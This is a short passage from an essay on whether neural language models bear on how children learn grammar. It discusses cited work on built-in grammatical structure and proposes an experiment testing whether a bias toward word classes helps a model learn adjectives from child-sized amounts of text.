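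Even a fully fluent model would not settle the narrower claim about children, because it would have read far more than any child hears. Lidz and Howitt (2026), in *LLMs are not children*, point out that 18-month-olds already have a good idea of what can occur in their language. Futrell and Mahowald answer that building grammatical structure into networks has made them only somewhat more efficient learners, so there is no evidence that such structure is the main thing networks lack. McCoy's network suggests that such structure can help a lot in a small domain like syllables.

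Researchers could test this for adjectives. They could use McCoy's method to give one of two models a preference for general word classes, then train both on as many words as a child hears. Both models would then encounter new words only before nouns, as in *the daxy woman*. If the model with the preference needed much less text before it could use the new words after *is*, a general category would be valuable to a learner with a child's experience, even if a learner with enough text could manage without it.
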